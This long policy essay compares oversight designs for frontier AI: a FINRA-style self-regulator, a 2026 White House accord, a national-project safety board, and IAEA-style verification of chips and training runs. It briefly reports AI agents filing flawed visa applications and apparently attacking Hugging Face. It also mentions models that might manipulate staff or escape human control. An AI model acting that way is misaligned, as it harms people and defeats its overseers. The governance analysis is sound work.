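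Congress could also eliminate the Illinois audits before they begin by passing the FRONTIER Act without Representative Trahan's changes. Illinois has agreed to accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own, but only if the federal rules include audits that are at least substantially equivalent.

Choosing auditors by lot would protect them from politicians and clients. If a state kept a list of qualified firms and drew one for each developer every year, neither the developer nor the governor could pick a friendly auditor for a particular model. Both would still want to influence which firms were on the list, so the law would have to set out specific grounds for removing a firm and allow the firm to appeal to a court.

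## A self-regulatory body for AI companies, and the White House accord

In the summer of 2026 Google, Demis Hassabis and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent all wanted a self-regulatory organisation to decide which tests an AI model must pass and which auditors are fit to run them. A self-regulatory organisation is a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government supervisor. They had in mind the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. In September the leading AI companies signed a much weaker agreement with the White House, a one-page voluntary accord.

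### How FINRA makes and enforces a rule

FINRA is a private nonprofit corporation, but nearly every firm that sells securities to the public has to belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA.

1. FINRA's staff draft a rule and usually ask for public comments. In May 2019 they suggested that brokers with unusually bad records should have to set money aside, so that customers who won claims against them would get paid.
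2. FINRA's board approves the text and files it with the SEC. It filed this one in November 2020.
3. The SEC publishes the proposal, invites more comments, and approves or rejects it. This can take up to 240 days from publication, and if the SEC misses its final deadline, the rule counts as approved. It approved the broker rule in July 2021.
4. The rule then binds every member. This one took effect in January 2022.
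5. FINRA's examiners look for violations, and most cases end in a settlement. If a firm contests the charge, a panel of one FINRA hearing officer and, usually, two people from the industry decides the case. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court.

A private body can also be slow. The broker rule took 32 months from first public draft to taking effect, which would be far too slow for AI. FINRA, the private body, took 18 of those months before it filed the rule, and the SEC took about eight.

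FINRA was also slow to use its new power. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, which found that FINRA restricted no firms in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. SLCG works on securities lawsuits, so it may be more inclined than most to find fault with brokers. The rule also gives a firm one chance to cut staff before the restrictions apply. But Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has also said that its fines are too low and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

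FINRA's predecessor failed more seriously. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that Nasdaq dealers hardly ever quoted many popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, which earned the dealers more on every trade. Two years later the SEC concluded that the predecessor had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The predecessor agreed to fill at least half its board with people from outside the industry.

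Christie and Schultz could find the pattern because Nasdaq's prices were public. Most results of dangerous-capability tests on AI models would be secret, so outsiders would have much more trouble noticing that a regulator had been lenient with a developer.

### Four proposals in four months

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) recounts that he suggested a FINRA for AI in April 2026 and that Google published a framework with the same structure, called FARO, in June. FARO would apply to foreign models sold in the United States, and Google expects countries to eventually test their own companies' models and accept one another's approvals.

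In a personal essay published on 14 July, Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test the most capable models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, developers could be required to pass them before offering a model in the United States.

Three days later Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. According to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Claims Journal's reprint of the story, the plan aimed to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted hacking and AI companies frustrated by the government's inconsistency. Both industries would help set the standards. This would give the regulator a powerful supporter outside the AI industry, which proposals for an AI authority usually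 lack.

| | Hassabis | Bessent's plan | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises the body? | The federal government | The SEC | A new agency built from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Who pays? | AI companies | Unclear | Computing providers, through a levy |
| Who governs it? | A board with independent technical experts | Unclear | A board with an independent majority |
| Do developers have to take part? | Not at first | Unclear | Yes |

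The people the body would regulate liked the idea. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who seldom agree, both called Hassabis's plan "thoughtful". David Sacks, who usually opposes anything resembling a licence, preferred it to direct government regulation. The companies may have expected to control the body. They had also just seen the Commerce Department take two Anthropic models off the market in one evening, and a company may prefer strict rules that it can predict to lenient ones that an official can change by letter.

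Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, accepted that a voluntary start was practical but wanted a clear plan for making the tests compulsory. His complaint is fair, because companies could argue for years about whether the tests worked well enough to be made compulsory.

The SEC has more experience than anyone in overseeing self-regulatory bodies, but as supervisor it would lack the technical knowledge and security clearances to judge a test for biological weapons.

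### Who would sit on the board

Thomas's design is the most detailed of the four. Every American developer with a model trained with at least 10^26 operations would be a member. The members would elect the industry's representatives to the board, so that no company would have a permanent seat. Independent governors, with no significant business ties to a member, would outnumber the industry's representatives by two or three.

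Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years. The supervising agency could veto a new governor, but only the board could remove a sitting one. This protection from removal matters more now that *Trump v. Slaughter* has ended it at ordinary regulatory agencies.

However, the rule for choosing independent governors gives the industry a good deal of power. Each candidate would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. On a board with seven independent and five industry governors, three industry governors could block any candidate. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, but an expert who had called for a pause, or testified against a developer in court, would probably never get three industry votes.

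He expects members to favour enforcement because they want the body to examine their rivals. This is plausible when one company has already paid for a safeguard that another lacks. But FINRA has thousands of members with different interests, and an AI body would have only a handful. If five companies each expected to fail a test eventually, all five would have a reason to want lenient examiners.

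Thomas would pay for the body with a levy on computing providers, who would pass the cost on to their customers. He estimates that an engineer good enough to test frontier models costs about $1 million a year. At that rate, 300 engineers would cost $300 million, which a 0.1 percent levy would raise if customers spent $300 billion on computing. The law would set a minimum and a maximum levy, and the minimum would prevent the body's leaders from turning down the money as the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did.

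The levy would make the body less dependent on any single developer, though not on the industry as a whole. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell computing, but Google also trains frontier models, and Microsoft and Amazon are large investors in OpenAI and Anthropic. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) proposes a stricter separation, in which no industry money would pay for deciding what counts as safe. Companies would fund only shared testing equipment, and they would sign multi-year agreements tying their funding to access to their models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either one.

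The board's protection from the president is also its main legal weakness. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, people who exercise significant federal power must usually be nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. FINRA's officials do not go through that process. The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that campaigns for free markets, argued in a July 2026 brief that FINRA is therefore unconstitutional. It extended the argument to a FINRA for AI in an August blog commentary.

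FINRA and its predecessor have operated since 1939, so courts may well hesitate to accept that argument. If they did accept it, Congress could let the president appoint the board, but he could then probably dismiss its members too, and the body would lose its main advantage over an ordinary agency.

### From a failed test to court

Suppose a developer finishes a model in March, and the body finds that the model substantially helps untrained people make a dangerous virus. In Thomas's design, the dispute could go through these stages.

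1. The body already has a rule that requires this test. Its technical staff drafted the rule, and its board and the supervising agency approved it. If the body had neglected the subject, the agency could have set a deadline for a proposal and then imposed its own rule.
2. Because the model fails, the developer may not deploy it, even for its own employees.
3. The developer disputes the result. Enforcement staff, who work separately from the people who designed the test, look for a settlement. The developer might add a filter for questions about viruses and take the test again.
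4. If they cannot agree, the body holds a formal hearing. The losing side can appeal to the board.
5. The next appeal goes to the supervising agency, and the last one to a federal court.

The fifth stage is the first in which someone who judges the model owes their job to the president. Thomas would build the supervisor from CAISI and leave it in the Commerce Department. A president who wanted the model released could press the head of this agency to overturn the result. In 2026, according to Kahn, the administration replaced its first choice as CAISI director because he had once worked for Anthropic, and another director resigned after about three months.

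A court would probably not correct such a decision. The developer would have no reason to sue, and the self-regulatory body might not be able to, since the D.C. Circuit held in 2005 that FINRA's predecessor could not appeal when the SEC overturned its punishment of a broker. Congress could at least require the agency to publish its reasons with the test results. The board could also object in public, because the agency could not dismiss board members for doing so.

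Another problem is whether the model can be released during the dispute. If it stays off the market and the test turns out to be wrong, the developer may have lost the model's most profitable months. But if the developer releases it, a dangerous recipe could spread before anyone hears the appeal.

Courts may restrict the choice. In a case brought by the brokerage Alpine Securities, the D.C. Circuit concluded in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC reviewed the decision, because expulsion could end the firm's business. Blocking a model could cost a large developer billions of dollars, though it would not destroy the company. If judges applied the same reasoning, the supervising agency would have to review each block before it took effect, which would give the president's appointee a role from the beginning.

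A good law could make that review less open to pressure. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests fixed deadlines, temporary safeguards during an appeal and a single designated court. For example, the agency might have 60 days to decide, during which the developer could offer the model only to vetted research hospitals.

Thomas's plan would also help people inside a developer who are the first to see a problem. Each company would name safety officers to sign off on its tests, and the body could require them to be licensed. A committee of these officers from all the companies could take concerns directly to the board. A chief executive could still dismiss an officer who refused to sign, but would have to find another licensed person willing to sign. The dismissed officer could use the licence to work for a competitor.

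Foreign developers would have to follow the body's rules without having a vote. Some models, including many Chinese ones, have weights that anyone can download, which leaves the body no seller to discipline. American companies could therefore offer these models only if the supervising agency had tested and registered them. This would work fairly well for businesses but would hardly stop a determined individual from downloading an untested model.

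### Why private regulators become more public

Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute, expects any such body to lose its independence over time, as stock exchanges did. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 largely let exchanges govern themselves. William O. Douglas, a later SEC chairman, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun "behind the door" and hoping never to use it.

Self-regulation benefited the members of the New York Stock Exchange. Its brokers had charged fixed minimum commissions since 1792, and the SEC did not end the practice until May 1975. That year Congress also gave the SEC the power to approve many more of the exchanges' rules and to change them. FINRA now works under that stricter system.

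Constitutional law also requires that public officials keep the final say when Congress lets a private body help regulate an industry. In November 2022, a federal appeals court struck down a law that let a private authority regulate horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the commission that power the following month. Frazier points out that close supervision makes such a body more likely to survive in court but brings back the approvals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

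It also restores the president's influence. Thomas's supervisor would have strong powers from its first day, whereas securities regulation took four decades to reach that point. It could edit the body's rules, approve its budget and enforce the law itself. Thomas would limit those edits to particular subjects and require reasons for them. Even so, the body's independence would depend largely on the supervisor choosing not to use all its powers, as the SEC usually does with FINRA. An administration that cared strongly about one company's model might not show that restraint.

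Frazier would split the work among several private bodies, each supervised by an agency with expertise in the subject. A body for hacking might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. A federal agency would make or review any decision to block a model. Each body would have less power than a single regulator, so capturing one would matter less. But the same president would control all the supervising agencies, and a general-purpose model might need approval from all of them. The plan therefore limits the power of private regulators more than it limits political pressure.

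*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) draws on the history of finance to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play only a narrow role alongside public oversight. A related objection is that voters could not remove a private board that decides how much help with a virus is too much. As with an AI authority, Congress could answer part of this objection by setting the acceptable level of risk itself.

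### What the companies signed

A compulsory body needs an act of Congress, but by September the administration was instead stressing the companies' own responsibility. Bessent said the government would not act as a "liability shield" for AI developers (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each promised four layers of control:

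1. Internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

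The company designs the first layer itself, and the last three layers check it. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), so a company that intended to test for very little could still get a good report. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that the accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, so two companies could both pass after very different audits.

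There is still a reasonable case for the accord. Trump could get it signed in a day, while Congress might have spent years arguing over a FINRA for AI. He also defended it openly, calling it "morally binding" and saying that AI companies should police themselves. Voters who think this is too lenient know whom to blame, unlike after the private talks that ended the restrictions on Anthropic's models. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also signed, though he had resisted calls for an industry-wide slowdown.

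The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) warns that these meetings could cause antitrust problems, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Thomas's design would include an antitrust exemption for safety work. Without one, the companies' lawyers may keep them from agreeing on anything that would delay a product, including some serious safety standards.

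### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal AI policy and send him recommendations within 120 days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael of the Defense Department. The president can remove all four from their posts.

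The deadline depends on when the 120 days began. MeriTalk (2026) counts from 4 October, which gives 1 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from 15 October, when the group adopted its charter at its first meeting, which gives 12 February. At that meeting the group also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules.

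The group may still recommend some. During tests between May and August, Anthropic's AI agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Clayton gave this as an example of why the group was considering compulsory incident reports, and said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat".

Michael will set up the system through which companies report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. He negotiated for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic and still calls the company a security risk. Anthropic would have to report its accidents to an official who could use them against it. Other developers may tell him less as a result. Sending the reports to an office with no role in buying AI would avoid this problem.

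### The first deadlines

The task force met the six companies on 3 December and set dates for some of their promises. CNA (2026) gives the details from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It "will aim to" have its board committee meet by then to review whether it is complying.

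These dates make the accord more useful, because journalists can ask each company on 1 January for the name of its auditor. Illinois does not require audits until 2028, so the accord could bring auditors into the largest developers a year earlier. But the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. None of the announced dates is for a finished audit, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had tested a model.

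The answers to the five questions show how far the accord is from a regulator.

| | Thomas's design | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes its members? | Members elect industry governors; both groups of governors approve independent ones; only the board can remove them | Each company chooses its own internal team, auditor and board committee |
| Who pays for it? | Computing providers, through a levy set by law | Each company |
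| What is its mandate? | To write and enforce rules against catastrophic risk | To check whether a company's own controls work |
| What information can it demand? | Access to a developer's work from choosing training data to monitoring released models | Whatever the company agrees to show |
| Do its decisions bind? | Yes, with appeals to the supervisor and a court | No |

Neither arrangement lets a president dismiss the people who do the checking. Thomas's design would protect them by law from the companies too, but under the accord a company could replace an auditor whose report it disliked. The accord also does not stop the government from acting as it did in June. Even if Fable 5 had passed an audit under the accord, the Commerce Department could still have restricted it the same evening.

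### Is Bessent's plan still alive?

It is unclear whether the administration is still working on Bessent's plan. When Claims Journal published its account in July, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan and Trump had not yet seen it. Officials described it as one of several proposals.

Bessent's later remarks are some evidence against it. HotNews.ro's *Secretarul Trezoreriei SUA îi compară pe șefii din AI cu Hannibal Lecter* reports that, in an interview broadcast on 3 October, he compared AI executives who ask for regulation to the film murderer Hannibal Lecter begging someone to stop him before he kills again, and said they should slow down on their own. He is also not among the four leaders of the task force.

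But the accord leaves room for turning its promises into law later, and the task force has not yet made its recommendations. Clayton would understand a FINRA for AI better than most officials, since he chaired the SEC, which oversees FINRA, from 2017 to 2020. Dave McCormick, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, also supports the idea. The White House therefore seems to have put the plan aside rather than rejected it.

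If Trump took it up again, he could start without Congress. Thomas suggests using the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use against Anthropic, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust law. Federal agencies could then limit their AI purchases to companies that follow the resulting standards. That would give the body real influence over developers that want government contracts, but a later president could end the arrangement just as easily.

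A permanent body would need support from the new Democratic majorities in Congress, which may prefer stronger public powers. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. A self-regulatory body could test the models, and a public official could make the final decision on whether to halt deployment.

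## International bodies and the rivalry between the United States and China

Even an independent American regulator cannot order a Chinese company to stop training a model. It could keep the finished model out of American offices, as Google's FARO plan would, but the training would continue abroad. Each country's fear of the other also weakens its rules at home. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that lobbyists seem to have turned Congress away from strict safety rules by warning that such rules would give China the lead. The Chinese government backed away from stricter proposals amid talk that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security.

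The United States and China face the same race dynamic as competing companies, except that no higher authority can impose a common rule on two states. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) reports that when Vice President JD Vance was asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

An agreement among a few countries could cover most of the hardware. The United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent, according to a UN report described in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The table applies the five questions to four bodies that might restrain the race or make it less dangerous.

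| | Board of a national AI project (proposed) | International Atomic Energy Agency | UN scientific panel on AI | US–China dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes its members? | The president and Senate appoint; the president could probably remove | Member states | The UN General Assembly appoints, from the secretary-general's list | Each government sends its own officials |
| Who pays for it? | Congress | Member states | The UN | Each government |
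| What is its mandate? | Technical safety of one project | Keeping nuclear material out of weapons, and promoting peaceful uses | Summarising the science | Incident warnings and exchanges on testing |
| What information can it demand? | Anything inside the project | Records and access to sites, under each state's agreement | None | None |
| Do its decisions bind? | Yes, on the project | Its findings do not | No | No |

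### A board inside a national project

In 2024 a congressional advisory commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the government should do this, but asks how to make such a project safer. One advantage of a single project is that it could set limits without the risk of a less careful American company getting ahead.

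The main safeguard would be a board of technical experts with legal powers from Congress. The project's staff would have to show the board, with evidence, that a model was safe enough at four points:

1. Before its main training run.
2. After that run, before the further training that shapes its behaviour.
3. Before the project's own researchers use it.
4. Before it gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

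A supermajority of the board would have to agree each time. In an emergency, any employee could also stop a training run through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior staff, and the board would decide when to resume.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing the board much as the United States appoints its nuclear regulators. On a five-member board that needed a two-thirds majority, two members could block a training run. But since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss both. If the law counted only the members present, the other three could approve the run the same day. If the law instead required four votes regardless of vacancies, the president would need the Senate to confirm at least one replacement.

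A president would be most tempted to do this when a rival was close. Suppose the board sees a 5 percent chance of losing control of the next model and wants six more months of safety work, while intelligence agencies think China is three months behind. Under the proposal, the board judges only technical safety, so it could not weigh that risk against the danger of China taking the lead. Weighing the two is a political judgement that an elected president has a good claim to make.

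However, the president would rely on an estimate of China's progress that could easily be wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress had led them to take too many risks. She would give the job of tracking rivals to people outside the teams building the AI, because those teams have a reason to exaggerate the threat.

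The board could not pause China's programme, even if the president always obeyed it. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the United States to tell China about any long pause, ideally with evidence of the danger, and to start negotiating. A national laboratory would already have developed ways to check that both sides were complying.

### How the atomic agency works

Proposals for international control of AI often start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons. Its roughly 180 member states pay its regular budget of more than €400 million a year, and the United States contributes about a quarter. Thirty-five members sit on its board, which chooses the director general with the approval of the full membership.

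Most countries without nuclear weapons have agreed to declare all their nuclear material. Inspectors count it, seal it and watch it with cameras. This system failed in Iraq in the 1980s, when inspectors checked the declared material while scientists worked on a bomb in buildings the inspectors did not visit. More than 140 countries have since accepted an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice.

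The nuclear powers have much lighter obligations to the IAEA than other countries do. The United States and China choose which of their civilian sites the agency may inspect, so a copy of the IAEA for AI would be weakest in the two countries that matter most. A closer precedent is the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. They destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and inspected each other for 13 years. Each kept inspectors at the gates of a missile factory in the other country.

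### Iraq in 2003

In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, which the United States and Britain accused of rebuilding its weapons programmes. On 7 March 2003, after 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that inspectors had found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme". He added that documents supposedly showing Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic.

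Nine days later, Vice President Dick Cheney said ElBaradei was wrong and pointed out that the agency had underestimated Iraq before. The invasion began on 20 March. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

The IAEA was independent enough that the United States, its largest funder, could not change its findings on Iraq, but those findings did not prevent the 2003 war. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, but found little support, and the board reappointed him. When the agency finds a violation, its board can refer the case to the Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto.

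An AI inspectorate built this way could report that a rival was keeping its promise, but it could not restrain a government that had already decided to race. That government could also argue as Cheney did. If inspectors had once missed a secret data centre, the government could easily dismiss them the next time they reported finding nothing.

### What inspectors would have to check

Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that an AI data centre leaves no such physical trace, because the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model and to answer customers' questions. AI inspectors would therefore have to track chips, monitor data centres and check individual training runs.

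New chips are the easiest to track. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips. Only three firms make the special memory those chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could count nearly every new chip, though they would also need access to the factories China is building for itself.

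*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks on a chip's location, user and use that could be in place in about a year. The checks are meant to enforce American export controls but could later help monitor an international agreement. The Chinese government already worries about hidden vulnerabilities in Nvidia's chips, so it would probably want to help design the checks.

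Checking a training run is harder. In one method that Baker and colleagues describe, the developer keeps a record of what its chips did. Inspectors choose parts of the recorded work and rerun them on a small, separate cluster that both sides trust. If the results differ, the record is false. Power meters help show whether the record is complete. If the recorded work would use only 7 of the 10 megawatts that a site drew, the developer has to account for the other 3. Other devices could record the data passing between chips.

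Most of this equipment is not ready. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* offers a schematic design for one such recording device. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 methods and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Meters built into chips, for example, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

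Governments could already use physical inspections, interviews with staff, whistleblower programmes and spying to verify an agreement about AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that greater physical access can often make up for missing technology. As a last resort, inspectors could cut the power to a data centre and check that it stayed off. A complete halt is therefore easier to verify than a rule that allows some uses and forbids others.

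Giving inspectors greater access would also make China more worried about spying. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used a UN inspection team in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. An inspector who could copy a model's weights would be even more useful to a rival. Baker and colleagues therefore favour methods that let inspectors check a claim without seeing the secret information it is based on.

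### Data centres that nobody declares

Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden data centres are the weakest point in any agreement. The table lists their estimates for three sizes of site alongside the time each would need for a training run. Chips are counted as equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia model from 2022, and each is assumed to do 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum.

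| Chips | Power | What an outsider could see | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Unusually large cooling plant, which satellites can usually find | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9½ months | 79 years |

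The difficulty of detecting secret training depends on how much computing power a dangerous model needs. California's safety law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. To train one secretly in under a year, a country would need a site that satellites could probably find. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would set its limit at 10^24 operations. A country could exceed that limit within a year using one container full of chips. Better training methods reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs, so hidden sites become a bigger problem over time.

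These estimates assume that nobody tries to hide the site. If someone does, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They estimate that around a million of the 20.2 million AI chips made so far cannot be traced to an owner. However, their figures come from public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites.

Rules about using models would be even harder to enforce than rules about training them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that running a model takes relatively few chips, so monitoring gives high confidence only if it covers nearly every relevant cluster.

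### The UN's scientific panel

The UN has created a much less ambitious body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The secretary-general proposes its 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them. In February 2026 the assembly approved the first group by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, the members come from 37 countries and serve three-year terms independently of any government, institution or company.

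The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The report found that few methods exist for controlling highly autonomous AI systems, and that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

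Maria Ressa, the other chair, said the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus. This makes the report harder to dismiss as one country's opinion, but also makes the panel slow to warn of dangers that experts still dispute. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel itself warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Its fuller report is not due until 2027.

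Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* describes the panel's role as scientific, not regulatory. Its findings can still help, because if the United States and China accepted the same estimate of the risk, they would have one less reason to disagree about slowing down. The American vote against the panel's members makes a shared estimate less likely.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026

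On 20 September in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed trade and AI with a Chinese team led by Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" but described the meeting as consultations on economic and trade issues.

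President Trump and President Xi met in Washington later that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But the White House said the two countries had agreed on a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). China's statement of 26 September called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

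On 10 November Bessent said that a meeting in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November, would take the dialogue further. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

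The channel could stop an accident from turning into a conflict. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might think the US government had ordered the attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on.

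The United States is not prepared for an incident in which an American developer's AI agents attack a Chinese company. California gives developers up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, and no federal law requires reports. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. In a similar attack on a Chinese company, the company's engineers might find the intruder before the US government knew there was anything to report.

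Beijing could also stop answering messages on an AI channel. It suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Defence officials from both countries met on 2–3 November 2026 to discuss improving crisis communication. Triolo thinks an AI channel could survive periods of tension if both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange.

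None of this slows the race, because the channel covers accidents and does not show whether a rival has paused. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

### Would China keep a promise to slow down?

Sceptics expect China to cheat on any agreement, and think an American pause would only let it take the lead. The Soviet Union is a strong precedent, since it joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons while running a huge secret programme to make them. Cheating might also be easier to hide in China, where a whistleblower takes a much greater risk than one in California. If the United States is only a few months ahead, it could lose its lead during a one-year pause that China ignored.

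This argument is convincing against a long American pause without verification, but weaker against an agreement with inspections, which the biological weapons treaty did not have. The 1987 missile treaty had inspections until 2001, and the United States first publicly accused Russia of breaking it in 2014.

Inspections don't have to catch every violation immediately. A secret site with 10,000 chips would need nine and a half months for a run of 10^26 operations. If the other country had paused but kept a million chips, it could do the same run in about three days, or within a week at half the efficiency, so it could still catch up if inspectors found the site after six months. This approach requires an agreement that lets both countries keep their chips, and it would not protect anyone from an accident at the secret site.

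China also has reason to want limits, because an AI system that escaped human control could harm both countries. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on arms control after the Cuban Missile Crisis despite their rivalry. But China and the United States may not want the same agreement. McGuire thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. A freeze would preserve the American lead, so Beijing would probably want something in return, such as better access to chips.

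Chinese officials can doubt American promises too. In 2018 the United States left its nuclear agreement with Iran, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to it. A later president could abandon an AI agreement in the same way.

The two governments could test ways of checking on each other before either made concessions. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to see whether their instruments could verify a limit on such tests. The two countries had agreed on the limit in 1974, but it took legal effect only in 1990. For AI, each side could let the other's engineers test their monitoring devices on an old data centre running a harmless model.
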